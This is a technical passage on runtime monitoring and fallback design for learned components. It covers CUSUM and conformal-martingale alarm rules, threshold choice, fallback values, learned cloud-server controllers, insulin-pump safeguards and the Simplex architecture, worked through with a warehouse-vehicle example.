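Accumulating scores also cannot help if every score is normal, as when a frozen camera keeps sending the same ordinary image. *CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) therefore scores whole windows of frames. It trains a network to recognise how a clip has been altered, for example by reversing it or shuffling its frames, and treats large errors as a sign of an unfamiliar sequence. A clip from a frozen camera looks the same in any order, so the network cannot tell whether it has been reversed or shuffled. The method limits the chance of a false alarm per window, but a vehicle that tests a new window in every cycle, ten times a second, still has 36,000 chances of a false alarm an hour.

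### The CUSUM test

The three-in-a-row rule wastes information. A score just above the threshold counts as much as an extreme one, and a single low score cancels the count. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up the strength of the evidence instead. The standard version, as Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, describe it, uses two probability distributions: f₀ for the scores of normal predictions and f₁ for the scores of bad ones. The test then works as follows:

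1. Start with a running sum W of zero.
2. For each new score x, calculate ℓ(x) = ln[f₁(x)/f₀(x)], which is positive if the score is more typical of a bad prediction.
3. Add ℓ(x) to W. If the result is negative, reset W to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when W reaches a threshold b.

Without the reset, an uneventful hour would push the sum far below zero, because ℓ(x) is negative on average in normal operation. A run of bad predictions would then first have to bring the sum back up to zero.

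Suppose the vehicle's normal scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and bad predictions raise the mean to 2. Then ℓ(x) = 2x − 2. With b = 10.5, and a pallet that comes into view in cycle 4, the test might run like this:

| Cycle | Score x | ℓ(x) | Running sum W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −1.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | −0.3 | −2.6 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
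| 5 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 4.4 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 7.6 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 8.4 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 11.4 (alarm) |

The alarm comes with the fifth bad prediction, after 0.5 s. No single score in the table is extreme.

A higher threshold b means fewer false alarms but a longer delay. For independent scores, the average time to a false alarm is at least e^b cycles, according to *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019). Xie and colleagues give the average delay as roughly b/D for large b, where D is the average of ℓ(x) over bad predictions (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). In this example D is 2, so a threshold of 10.5 gives a delay of about five cycles and an average of at least 36,000 cycles, or one hour, between false alarms. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 1.15 cycles to the delay.

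This favourable trade-off requires a score that separates good predictions from bad ones. If bad predictions raised the mean score to only 0.5, D would be 0.125 and the average delay would be 8.4 s, by which time the vehicle would have hit the pallet.

With the original scores, a monitor that tested each score separately would need a threshold of about 4.03 to limit false alarms to one an hour. It would take 47 cycles on average to detect the pallet. A three-in-a-row rule with the same false-alarm rate would take about 11 cycles. Xie and colleagues report that, for independent scores with known distributions, a slightly modified CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay for a given false-alarm rate.

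Engineers rarely have enough recorded failures to estimate f₁. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (2026), which detects failures of learned robot controllers, estimates the reference mean and standard deviation for its CUSUM test from 50 successful episodes. It does this separately for each detector because their scores have different scales. The failure detectors in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) add up all the scores since the start of the task and compare the total with a calibrated threshold. This is reasonable for short tasks of similar length, but on a vehicle that runs all day, a sum of positive scores would eventually cross any threshold.

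### Conformal martingales

A conformal martingale needs neither f₀ nor f₁, because it uses only the rank of each score. Statisticians describe it as a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the scores have changed. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, set out the method. One simple version is:

1. Rank the new score among all the scores so far, including the calibration scores. Let p be the share of scores that are at least as high, with ties broken at random.
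2. Multiply the capital by a betting factor, such as 1/(2√p). This factor is 5 for p = 0.01, 1 for p = 0.25 and 0.5 for p = 1.
3. Raise an alarm when the capital reaches a threshold c.

If the scores are exchangeable, p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, whatever the earlier values were. The betting factor then averages exactly 1, so the gambler cannot expect to gain. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the capital ever reaches c is at most 1/c. With c = 100, the chance of ever having a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the system runs. At the start of a run, three p-values of 0.01 in a row would raise the capital to 125 and cause an alarm.

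Later in the run, detection is much slower. Although the average factor is 1, the capital shrinks in most sequences of bets, in this version typically by about 18% per cycle. After one minute of normal operation, it is around 10⁻⁵⁰. If the pallet then produces p-values of 0.01, the alarm takes 75 cycles, or 7.5 s. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) proves that the standard method's delay can grow in proportion to the time before the change.

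Vovk and colleagues remedy this by comparing the capital with its lowest earlier value instead of with 1, much like CUSUM's reset. With a threshold c of 36,000, seven p-values of 0.01 in a row, which take 0.7 s, are then always enough to raise an alarm. However, the guarantee is weaker. It ensures that the average time to a false alarm is at least c cycles, but no longer limits the chance of ever raising one. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas point out that any test with a finite average time to a false alarm is certain to raise one eventually. A long average time also permits many early alarms if a few runs are very long. Their own test, which restarts the betting in every cycle, also limits the chance of a false alarm within m cycles to m/c. If c cycles last one day, the chance of a false alarm in an eight-hour shift is at most one in three.

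Bhattacharyya and Ramdas also give a version that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Its detection delay grows only with the logarithm of the time before the change, and in a simulation with late changes it was about 350 times as fast as the standard method.

The choice of score can affect the delay before an alarm more than the choice of alarm rule. Vovk and colleagues fed their monitors data on white wines and then switched to red. Three alarm rules usually had similar median delays when they used the same score, but changing the score moved the simplest rule's median delay from 29 wines to 720.

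All these guarantees require exchangeable or independent scores, and scores from camera frames are neither. Cai and Koutsoukos note that the capital would keep growing in ordinary driving. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) warns that Ville's bound applies only if each betting factor is fair given everything before it.

The method in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) meets this condition without requiring independent steps. It monitors a barrier function B, a learned measure of danger that should not rise on average from one step to the next, whatever has happened so far. Before each step, the monitor chooses a stake λ ≥ 0, small enough that the capital cannot become negative. After the step, it multiplies the capital by 1 + λ(B_new − B_old). If B meets its requirement, this factor averages at most 1.

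The false-alarm bound applies to each episode, so with a bound of 1% and 200 trips a day, the warehouse vehicle could still average two false alarms a day. An alarm means the safety argument behind B no longer fits the data. It does not predict a collision. The calculation took only 0.43 ms per step on a learned robot controller.

### Results on driving and taxiing

Cai and Koutsoukos tested conformal martingales on a simulated emergency-braking system that processes 20 frames a second. A network used images to estimate the distance to a stopped car, and its training data contained only light rain. In 92 of 200 runs, the rain became heavier than in training. In one of those runs, the distance error reached almost 11 m and the braking car crashed.

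One monitor limited the effect of related frames by calculating the capital from only the last 5 to 20 frames. The other used several reconstructions of the current frame and added a CUSUM test. Both detected heavy rain in all 92 runs where it occurred, with average delays of 12 to 21 frames, or 0.6 to 1.0 s. They raised false alarms in zero to two of the other 108 runs, depending on the settings.

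Cai and Koutsoukos found their thresholds by searching for settings with an average delay below 25 frames, so Ville's bound does not cover the result. The test was also short, about 13 minutes in total if each of the 108 runs lasted 7 s, like the normal run they describe in detail. Even if no false alarm occurred in that time, the true rate could be as high as 14 an hour at 95% confidence. The version with 20 reconstructions was too slow, taking 75 ms per frame when a new frame arrived every 50 ms.

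Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, limited missed detections instead of false alarms. They simulated an aircraft that uses a camera to taxi along a runway, in weather that could worsen during the run. For each calibration run in which the error in the position estimate exceeded its tolerance, they recorded the outlier score at the first moment this happened. They set the threshold low enough that nearly all these scores exceeded it. Each of these runs contributes only one score, so it does not matter that successive frames are related.

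They calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested it on 900. The share of missed failures stayed within the guaranteed limit at every setting, and with a limit of 5% there were almost no false alarms. A 5% limit requires at least 19 recorded failures. Collecting them is easy in a simulator, but a warehouse would need test drives with obstacles that cannot damage the vehicle.

### Choosing the threshold

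Comparing the average delay with the time budget can be misleading, because one late alarm may mean a collision. The vehicle's budget of 1.4 s allows 14 bad predictions. In the CUSUM example, the sum of 14 values of ℓ(x) has a mean of 28 and a standard deviation of 7.5, which gives the share of alarms that come too late:

| Minimum average time to a false alarm | Threshold b | Average delay | Alarms after 1.4 s |
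|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 10.5 | 0.5 s | at most 1% |
| One day | 13.7 | 0.7 s | at most 3% |
| One year | 19.6 | 1.0 s | at most 13% |

With a threshold of 19.6, the average alarm leaves 0.4 s to spare, yet up to one in eight is too late.

The best row depends on how bad a late alarm is compared with a false one. Suppose the vehicle meets a run of bad predictions every 83 hours, every late alarm leads to a collision, and a collision is as bad as 1,000 false alarms. At the limits in the table, the two kinds of error together are as bad as 1.1 false alarms an hour with the lowest threshold, 0.4 with the middle one and 1.6 with the highest. If a collision were as bad as 10,000 false alarms, the lowest threshold would be best. Where a collision could injure someone, engineers would instead set a maximum share of late alarms and accept the resulting false alarms. If there are too many false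 alarms, the vehicle needs a better score or a lower speed.

The best threshold also changes with the situation. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) argues that choosing it well is especially important in physical systems, because the expected damage from an undetected attack depends on the detector's performance. When the warehouse vehicle drives slowly and has more time to react, it could use a much higher threshold than at full speed. Cao and colleagues vary their threshold during an episode. They can make it stricter in the early steps and keep the same false-alarm bound, or make it more sensitive and accept a higher bound.

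### When the threshold goes out of date

A threshold suits only the kind of scores engineers chose it for. Suppose the warehouse's new yellow lamps raise the mean of the normal scores from 0 to 0.5, while the predictions stay correct. With b = 10.5, a standard approximation puts the average time between false alarms at about five hours before the change (the one-hour guarantee is cautious) and about two minutes after it. Scores can also drift downwards, which is harder to notice because the vehicle stops less often. Retraining the network changes its features, so it also requires a new threshold. Sinha and colleagues' guarantee similarly weakens as conditions move away from those in the calibration runs.

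A second, slower test can reveal such drift. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) trains a network to guess which of two observations is more recent. If nothing has changed, the network is right half the time. Each correct guess multiplies the capital by 1.46 and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.54. The test raises an alarm when the capital reaches 100, which limits the chance of a false alarm to at most 1%. On simulated taxiing and a robot test bed, it detected gradual changes up to 11 times as fast as an earlier method. It uses one observation per episode and needs at least 13 episodes to raise an alarm. Luo and colleagues intend it to guide decisions between deployments, not to trigger a safety response during one.

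An alarm from a drift test does not show that the predictions have become worse. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) found that conformal martingales do not generally distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. In one experiment, they detected a change that reduced accuracy by more than 10% in only a small fraction of 50 runs. To find out whether the predictions are still good, someone has to compare a sample of them with the true values.

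Automatic recalibration is risky because the monitor can come to treat a lasting fault as normal. In one of the wine tests, the capital stopped growing after about 900 red wines, once red wine counted as normal. Engineers can avoid this by adding new reference scores only after someone has checked the predictions from the same period.

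## Fallback values

When an alarm goes off, the vehicle's motor controller still needs a speed in the same 100 ms cycle. A fallback value replaces the prediction and has the same form, so engineers don't have to change the rest of the loop. (A fallback controller, covered in the next section, takes over the whole control task.) The component can return a fixed constant, the last trusted value, a clipped version of the prediction, or the output of a simpler model or rule.

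### A fixed constant

The warehouse vehicle could fall back to a constant crawling speed of 0.3 m/s after every alarm. A constant needs no sensor, takes no computing time and never goes out of date. But engineers have to choose it in advance, and it has to be acceptable in every situation where an alarm might occur.

Crawling delays the collision with the film-wrapped pallet but does not prevent it. The vehicle is 6 m away when the bad predictions begin. It covers 0.8 m before it starts to slow down and another 1.5 m while slowing to 0.3 m/s. Unless something else stops it, it hits the pallet about 12 s later with 2% of the energy it would have had at full speed.

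In other places, a low speed is dangerous. Suppose the aisle crosses a forklift lane 4 m wide, the vehicle is 2 m long, and a traffic light holds the forklifts back for 8 s after the vehicle enters the lane. At 2 m/s, the vehicle clears the lane in 3 s. If it begins to slow to 0.3 m/s after 1 s, it needs another 9.7 s and is still in the lane when the forklifts get a green light. If it slows to 1 m/s instead, it clears the lane 4.6 s after entering.

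The engineers could therefore use 0.3 m/s in the aisles and 1 m/s in the crossing. The vehicle then has to know where it is. It could use magnetic markers in the floor, but should not rely on the camera model that has just caused the alarm. It also needs some evidence that nobody is standing in the lane. The agreement rule from the section on detection compares the speed with the clear distance that an ultrasonic sensor measures, and at 1 m/s it requires about 0.8 m of free space ahead.

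### The last trusted value

A held value usually fits the situation better than a constant, because the model computed it for almost the same scene. It works well for an isolated outlier, since the right speed rarely changes much in 100 ms. The component has to store recent predictions with the times of the images they were computed from.

The alarm comes 0.3 s after the first bad prediction, so the most recent predictions are bad too, and holding one of them would preserve the error. A CUSUM monitor helps identify the last good prediction, because its running sum starts to climb from zero at about the time the predictions go bad. In the earlier example, the pallet appeared in cycle 4 and the sum was last at zero in cycle 3, so the system should hold the prediction from cycle 3.

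Even the right choice of fallback value does not prevent the collision with the pallet. The last trusted speed was 2 m/s, for an aisle that looked clear, and the bad predictions are also 2 m/s. The monitor raises a correct alarm and the component replaces the prediction, but the speed stays the same, so the vehicle hits the pallet at full speed 3 s after the first bad prediction, as it would have without a monitor.

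A held speed therefore needs an expiry time, after which the component must return something else. Suppose the last trusted image showed a clear distance d. The vehicle drives at speed v, and an obstacle just beyond that distance may approach at speed u. If stopping takes the time t_stop and the distance d_stop, both including the switch, the vehicle can hold its speed for a time t as long as

(v + u) · t ≤ d − d_stop − u · t_stop

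At 2 m/s, the vehicle needs 1.6 s and 1.7 m to stop. With 6 m of clear aisle, the limit t is 2.15 s if the obstacle is stationary and 0.6 s if it is a person walking towards the vehicle at 1.4 m/s. If the vehicle travels at 0.5 m/s, it stops much sooner, and t for the same walking person rises to 2.7 s.

The expiry time is counted from the moment the camera took the trusted image. When the alarm goes off, that image is already 0.4 s old (one cycle until the first bad prediction and 0.3 s for detection). With a limit of 0.6 s, the vehicle may hold its speed for two more cycles. The calculation assumes that nobody enters the aisle from the side within those 6 m. Where people can enter, the last image offers no protection, and the vehicle should not hold a high speed even for one cycle.

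### Expiry times on cloud servers

*SOL* (Wang, Berger and colleagues, 2022) builds expiry times into a framework for small learned programs that manage servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud. These programs make decisions too often for a person to check. One predicts every second whether a faster processor clock would help the customer's software. Another lends out idle processor cores and predicts every 25 ms how many cores their owners will need next.

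Each program has two loops that run separately. The model loop collects data, learns and sends out predictions, each with an expiry time. The action loop uses a fresh prediction if one arrives within a fixed wait, and otherwise acts without one. The clock program waits up to 5 s and then returns to the normal frequency. The core-lending program waits up to 100 ms and then gives back all the borrowed cores. Its wait is shorter because a shortage of cores slows down customers' software at once, whereas a few seconds at a needlessly high frequency waste some power.

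The researchers tested the design by deliberately causing faults on one server. They delayed the clock program's model for 30 s just as the customer's software became idle. A version that waited for the next prediction kept the clock fast and used 36% more power, while the version with the 5 s limit used 3% more. In the core-lending program, delays of 1 s increased the slowest response times by up to 30% when the program waited for the model. The 100 ms limit reduced this increase by a factor of up to three.

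Expiry does not catch fresh but bad predictions, so the framework also checks the model's recent performance. While a model fails this check, the action loop receives a default prediction instead of the model's. Wang and colleagues broke the clock model so that it always chose the highest frequency. On software that mostly waited for a disk and gained nothing from a faster processor, power use rose by 268% without the check and by 18% with it. The model keeps running and learning during the fallback, which lets the framework detect a recovery. Default predictions that rely on recent measurements also expire.

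A third program decides which data can move to slower, cheaper memory, and its fallback has no expiry time. If a prediction is late, the data stay where they are. The program instead monitors memory accesses, and if more than 20% go to the slow memory, it moves the 100 busiest blocks back. On software designed to change its behaviour in awkward ways, the program met its performance target 66% of the time without any safeguards and 90% of the time with all of them. Monitoring works here because the harm builds up gradually and the program can undo it. It would not suit the warehouse vehicle, which must decide whether its held speed is too old before a collision happens.

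These experiments do not show how often such faults occur in normal operation. A fallback value is also easier to choose for the programs than for the vehicle. The normal clock frequency and a full set of cores are acceptable at any time, because servers ran that way before anyone added a model. No single value suits the vehicle in both the aisle and the crossing.

### Clipping to a safe range

A clipped prediction stays as close to the model's output as a safety limit allows. The agreement rule can provide this limit. With a braking rate b of 1.33 m/s² and a measured clear distance d, the highest speed that satisfies the rule is

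v_max = −0.4b + √((0.4b)² + 2bd)

For a clear distance of 1 m, v_max is 1.18 m/s. The component returns the lower of this limit and the prediction, so it would reduce a prediction of 2 m/s to 1.18 m/s and leave a prediction of 0.8 m/s unchanged. It can do this in every cycle without waiting for an alarm, which saves the 0.3 s that detection takes. As the vehicle approaches the film-wrapped pallet, the limit falls steadily and brings the vehicle to a halt. The limit is valid only while the distance reading used to calculate it is fresh.

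Clipping does not correct errors inside the allowed range. If the limit is 2 m/s but a fragile load makes 0.8 m/s the right speed, a prediction of 1.9 m/s passes unchanged. Clipping can also make a badly wrong prediction look plausible. It would reduce the networks' prediction of 2.5 m/s on the ramp to 2 m/s, the vehicle's top speed, and there is no reason to think that this speed is safe on a ramp. A prediction slightly outside the range may need only a small correction, but one far outside it is evidence that the model has failed, and the component should then use another fallback.

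Some situations also need a lower limit. In the forklift lane, the vehicle should drive at no less than 1 m/s until it leaves the lane. If a person then steps in front of it, the ultrasonic sensor brings the upper limit below 1 m/s, and no speed satisfies both limits. The system needs a plan for this case that a single number cannot express, such as stopping the vehicle and keeping the traffic light red for the forklifts.

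### A simpler model or rule

A simpler model or rule can respond to the current situation without using the doubtful prediction. For example, the vehicle could look up a speed in a table by load weight, floor marker and ultrasonic distance. That speed remains valid as long as the readings are fresh. The model or rule needs its own trustworthy inputs, though, because a smaller network that used the same camera images would probably miss the film-wrapped pallet too.

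Gohil and colleagues, the source of several detection results above, also measured what happens after a rejection. One case is Sinan, a machine-learning program that decides every second how much processor capacity to give each part of a large web application. Its training data covered up to 150 simultaneous users, and within that range the application almost never missed its response-time target. The miss rate was 5% at 200 users and over 22% at 450. With more users, the lists of posts grew longer, which slowed each request in a way the model had not learned.

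Doing nothing after a rejection would have left the application short of capacity, so the researchers fell back on an ordinary scaling rule. It adds 10% capacity when processor use reaches 60% and 30% when it reaches 70%, and removes capacity when use falls below 40%. The rule does not depend on earlier data from 450 users, because it reacts to the load on the processors. With conformal intervals to identify doubtful predictions, the combined system reduced missed targets by 2% to 11% and used about as much processor capacity as Sinan alone. A Bayesian network reduced them by 4% to 16%, but the engineers would have had to replace the original model to use it.

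A more cautious scaling rule, used all the time, missed the fewest targets, but it allocated up to three times as much processor capacity, an excess that a learned program should avoid. The rejection threshold sets the balance between missed targets and allocated capacity. When Gohil and colleagues raised the threshold, the system used the fallback less often and missed more targets under unfamiliar loads.

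The storage program mentioned earlier avoids choosing a fallback value. It normally sends a request to the second drive if it predicts that the first will be slow. When the input is far from the training data, it sends the request to both drives and cancels the slower copy. This reduced the average delay by 12% and the 99.9th-percentile delay by 56%, while duplicating 5.2% of requests. A version with Mahalanobis distance reduced them by 18% and 57%, but duplicated 17.3% of requests. The method suits storage because a duplicate request adds little work, but it would not work for setting a vehicle's speed, because a vehicle cannot try two speeds at once.

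The third case, the design of new servers, has no tight deadline. The fallback for a doubtful prediction is to run a detailed simulation, which takes hours, or to have a designer drop the proposed server from the list. The Bayesian network that flags doubtful cases is less accurate than the best ordinary model even when the fallback is not used. Its average error on familiar servers was 8.7%, compared with 6.6% for the ordinary model.

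Gohil and colleagues recommend that a fallback requiring heavy computation run only after a rejection, and that one requiring little computation run alongside the model in every cycle. The vehicle's lookup table requires little computation. If it runs in parallel with the network, its speed value is ready by the time the monitor rejects the prediction, and the switch takes no extra computing time.

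### Returning to an older policy

An older policy that a model has replaced is a natural fallback, because engineers already know how it behaves. *DEOXYS* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes such an arrangement at Microsoft. When a cloud server stops responding, a controller must either reboot it or redeploy its virtual machines (the customers' simulated computers) to another server. Finding the cause can take hours or days, so the controller must choose without knowing it. The old policy waited for a period that depended mainly on the hardware type, rebooted the server, and redeployed the machines only if the reboot failed.

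The new model estimates τ, the extra downtime from redeploying instead of rebooting, together with a confidence interval. If τ is positive, it recommends a reboot. The controller returns to the old policy when two conditions hold:

- τ lies between −1 and 1, in the anonymised time units of the paper.
- The confidence interval is more than 15 units wide.

Suppose τ is 0.5 and the interval runs from −9 to 10. Either action could be better, so the controller uses the old policy. If τ is −12 and the interval runs from −21.5 to −2.5, the estimate is just as imprecise, but the whole interval favours redeploying, so the controller follows the model. A narrow interval around zero does not trigger the fallback either, because the model then predicts with high confidence that the choice makes little difference. A monitor based only on interval width would reject useful recommendations.

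About 2.3% of cases triggered the fallback. In a controlled comparison, the version with the fallback had similar downtime to the version without it and an 18.1% lower rate of interruptions. The old policy was much worse overall, and the complete new system had 53% less average downtime in the main trial, which ran for four months in 2023. So a fallback has to be better than the model only in cases where the model's predictions are uncertain, not on average.

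The 18.1% figure may not be reliable. The new system handled 802 failures in the main trial, and 2.3% of these is about 18. Zhang and colleagues tested the fallback separately, but if that test was of similar size, a few servers could account for the difference.

If a server has failed more than ten times in ten days, the same controller redeploys its virtual machines whatever the model recommends, and engineers investigate. This rule applied to about 8% of cases and changed the decision in 13% of those. Over 96% of the servers in the changed cases were prone to errors that a reboot could not have fixed.

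An old policy can decay once nobody uses it every day. SE-ML's *Design Hierarchical Fallback Architectures for Resilient ML Inference*, a guide for engineers, recommends falling back first to a simpler model, then to a fixed rule, and finally to refusing to answer or asking a person. It advises testing each layer as thoroughly as the main model and writing the switching logic in ordinary software, and it describes an untested fallback that takes over under pressure as worse than none. It also recommends logging every use of a fallback, because a rising rate suggests that the main model is going out of date. In the warehouse, the log might show that most alarms come from one aisle with a new kind of packaging.

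### Limiting the loss without an alarm

All the fallbacks so far, apart from clipping and SOL's time limits, depend on a monitor that recognises a bad prediction. Learning-augmented algorithms need no monitor, because they use every prediction but limit their reliance on it enough to bound the loss if it is wrong. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and describes three kinds of guarantee, all based on the ratio of the algorithm's objective value to the lowest value possible in hindsight. Consistency is the worst ratio when the prediction is exactly right. Robustness is the worst ratio for any prediction, however wrong. Smoothness describes how the ratio grows with the prediction error.

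The standard example is ski rental. A skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 100, without knowing how long the season will last. The warehouse vehicle has the same problem when a pallet blocks its aisle. It can wait, adding a second of delay each second, or take a detour that adds 100 s. In hindsight, the best choice is to wait if the aisle clears within 100 s and otherwise to take the detour at once.

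Suppose a model predicts how long the blockage will last. If the vehicle simply obeys it, a wrong prediction of a short blockage could keep it waiting all day. A safer rule is to leave after 50 s if the model predicts at least 100 s, and after 200 s if it predicts less. The worst cases are then:

| Prediction | What happens | Time lost | Best possible | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Aisle stays blocked | 150 s | 100 s | 1.5 |
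| Long | Aisle clears just after 50 s | 150 s | 50 s | 3 |
| Short | Aisle clears within 100 s | Actual wait | Actual wait | 1 |
| Short | Aisle stays blocked | 300 s | 100 s | 3 |

The rule loses at most 1.5 times the best possible time when the prediction is right, and at most three times when it is wrong. In general, the engineers choose a parameter λ between 0 and 1, and the vehicle leaves after 100λ or 100/λ seconds, depending on the prediction. The consistency is then 1 + λ and the robustness 1 + 1/λ. With λ = 0.2, the vehicle loses at most 1.2 times the best possible time when the prediction is right, but can lose six times the best possible time when it is wrong. With λ = 1, the vehicle ignores the prediction and always leaves after 100 seconds, and both ratios are 2. According to Zhao and colleagues, no deterministic rule can improve this trade-off when the fixed time loss is large.

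Small errors usually cost less than the worst case. If η is the difference between the predicted and the actual duration and OPT is the best possible cost, the ratio is also at most

1 + λ + η / ((1 − λ) · OPT)

Suppose λ is 0.5, the model predicts 110 s and the aisle clears after 90 s. The bound on the ratio is then 1.94. The vehicle loses 150 s instead of 90 s, so the actual ratio is 1.67.

Choosing between the model and a safe rule by coin toss gives no comparable protection. If the loss from following a wrong prediction is unbounded, the expected loss from following it half the time is unbounded too. The vehicle also has to set λ before the prediction error is known. Zhao and colleagues point out that a rule for trusting the model less when the outlier score is high needs its own proof. Most of the theorems also leave out the computation needed to make the prediction and the effects of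 one component on another.

These guarantees suit losses such as time, energy and money. They are of little use for collisions, because a ratio is only meaningful if the lowest possible loss is greater than zero, and the lowest possible number of collisions is zero. The vehicle can use λ to decide how long to wait at a pallet, but it needs a firm speed limit when driving towards one.

### Insulin pumps

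Automated insulin delivery combines several fallbacks with a request to a person. A pump for people with type 1 diabetes delivers a small continuous supply of insulin, called basal insulin, and larger doses for meals or high glucose, called boluses. In automatic mode, a controller adjusts the supply using readings from a glucose sensor under the skin. Most commercial controllers use conventional adaptive control, in which engineers write the equations and the software adjusts some of the parameters to the patient. They have the same problem as a learned component, because they have to deliver some amount of insulin even when the readings are unreliable.

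The MiniMed 780G is designed to keep glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. According to Medtronic's *SmartGuard™ technology*, its automatic mode targets 100, 110 or 120 mg/dL and can add a correction bolus when readings exceed 120. The pump adjusts basal insulin every five minutes, according to a MiniMed guide for school nurses. This cycle is 3,000 times as long as the warehouse vehicle's, which leaves far more time for a human to answer.

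The pump's first fallback is a basal rate based on its record of recent insulin delivery instead of on sensor readings. This rate works much like a held value. MiniMed's *Returning to SmartGuard™ feature* gives its time limit as four hours, or 48 cycles, after which the pump may switch from automatic to manual mode and use basal rates that the patient and clinic have set in advance.

Four hours is a long time to hold a fixed rate. Suppose a pump keeps delivering a patient's recent average of 0.8 units an hour, but after exercise the patient needs only 0.5, and each unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL. After one hour the pump has delivered 0.3 units too many, enough to lower glucose by 15 mg/dL. After four hours the excess is 1.2 units, which could eventually bring a level of 120 mg/dL down to 60, below the intended range.

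Stopping insulin would not be a safe fixed fallback either. If the same patient needed 0.8 units an hour and received none for four hours, the shortfall would be 3.2 units, enough to raise glucose by 160 mg/dL. A longer interruption can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. A pause is appropriate when glucose is falling but not when it is rising, just as a low speed suits the aisle but not the crossing. The 780G may also leave automatic mode when the patient has suspended all delivery for four hours.

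After leaving automatic mode, the pump displays what the patient has to do. In MiniMed's example, the patient enters a blood-glucose reading, and the pump then resumes automatic control. This is a human query for a fact. The patient can usually get the reading from a finger prick in a minute or two, and does not have to judge how much insulin the controller should deliver. The reading comes from a separate meter, so a fault in the sensor does not affect it.

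While the pump waits for the patient to answer, it delivers insulin at the preset basal rate, so the supply continues even if a sleeping patient takes hours to respond. But the preset rate does not adjust to glucose, which leaves the patient without automatic protection against low or high levels during the wait. An alarm loud enough to wake the patient would shorten the wait, but it would also interrupt their sleep.

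In normal operation, users of the related 770G must enter meal carbohydrates and also enter blood-glucose values to calibrate the sensor, according to Medtronic's *Getting Started MiniMed 770G Smartguard AutoMode*. A request after a fault adds to this daily work, and each false alarm from a monitor would add a finger prick.

A learned controller could use the same preset rate, because a patient and clinic can choose it without knowing how the controller works. A rate based on the delivery history depends more on the controller. If the controller had given too much insulin for two hours before the alarm, a rate based on those two hours would continue the error. The pump would have to calculate the rate from an earlier period, much as the vehicle has to hold a speed from before the first bad prediction.

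## Fallback controllers and safe states

A fallback value changes the command within one cycle, but a heavy vehicle needs time and distance to carry it out. Suppose the warehouse vehicle is 1 m from the film-wrapped pallet and driving at 2 m/s when its component returns a speed of zero. The vehicle covers 0.2 m before the brakes engage and then hits the pallet at about 1.4 m/s, a collision that no other speed value would have prevented.

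A fallback controller takes over the whole manoeuvre, including braking, steering and warning lights, but it is still limited by momentum. It works only if it starts early enough, while the system is in a state the controller can recover from. The state is everything that determines how the system will move next, such as its position and speed.

### The recoverable set

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives the usual definitions. A state is admissible if it satisfies all safety constraints and operating limits. The recoverable set is a subset of the admissible states such that if the backup controller takes over anywhere in the set, the system stays in the set from then on. At 2 m/s and 1 m from the pallet, the vehicle is in an admissible state because it has not hit anything, but not in a recoverable one.

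For a backup that brakes evenly towards a stationary obstacle, a state with speed v and clear distance d is recoverable if

0.1v + v²/(2b) ≤ d

This is the agreement rule from the section on detection, except that it allows 0.1 s for switching alone instead of 0.4 s for detection and switching. The vehicle needs 1.7 m to stop from 2 m/s and 0.48 m from 1 m/s.

The set depends on the backup and on the machine's condition. If a wet floor reduces the braking rate to 0.8 m/s², the distance at 2 m/s rises from 1.7 m to 2.7 m. Engineers therefore have to calculate the set for the heaviest load and the most slippery floor they allow, or measure the braking rate while the vehicle is in use.

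### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001, uses two controllers. A complex controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the machine. The other is a simpler backup whose behaviour engineers have verified. A monitor tracks the machine's state and switches to the backup before the machine leaves the recoverable set, the states from which the backup can keep it safe.

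In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the principle with a sorting program. A fast program that nobody has managed to verify sorts a list, and a simple check tests whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow but verified program sorts the list instead, so the final output is always correct.

A control loop often has no such check, because nobody can tell whether a single command is correct. Sha's monitor instead checks where the command would lead. It rejects any command that might take the machine out of the region where the backup can stabilise it, and allows all others.

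The monitor checks the state only once per cycle, so it needs a margin. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a common method, which shrinks the recoverable set by the furthest the state can move in one cycle. At 2 m/s the vehicle moves 0.2 m per cycle, so the backup must take over once the clear distance falls below 1.9 m. At 1 m/s, the learned component could also speed the vehicle up during the cycle. If the vehicle can gain 0.1 m/s, the takeover distance is 0.67 m.

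Like clipping, this rule needs no outlier score, but it lets through any wrong prediction that keeps the vehicle within the limit. It can therefore allow a speed that would break a fragile load, unless the engineers have included the load's speed limit in the safety constraints.

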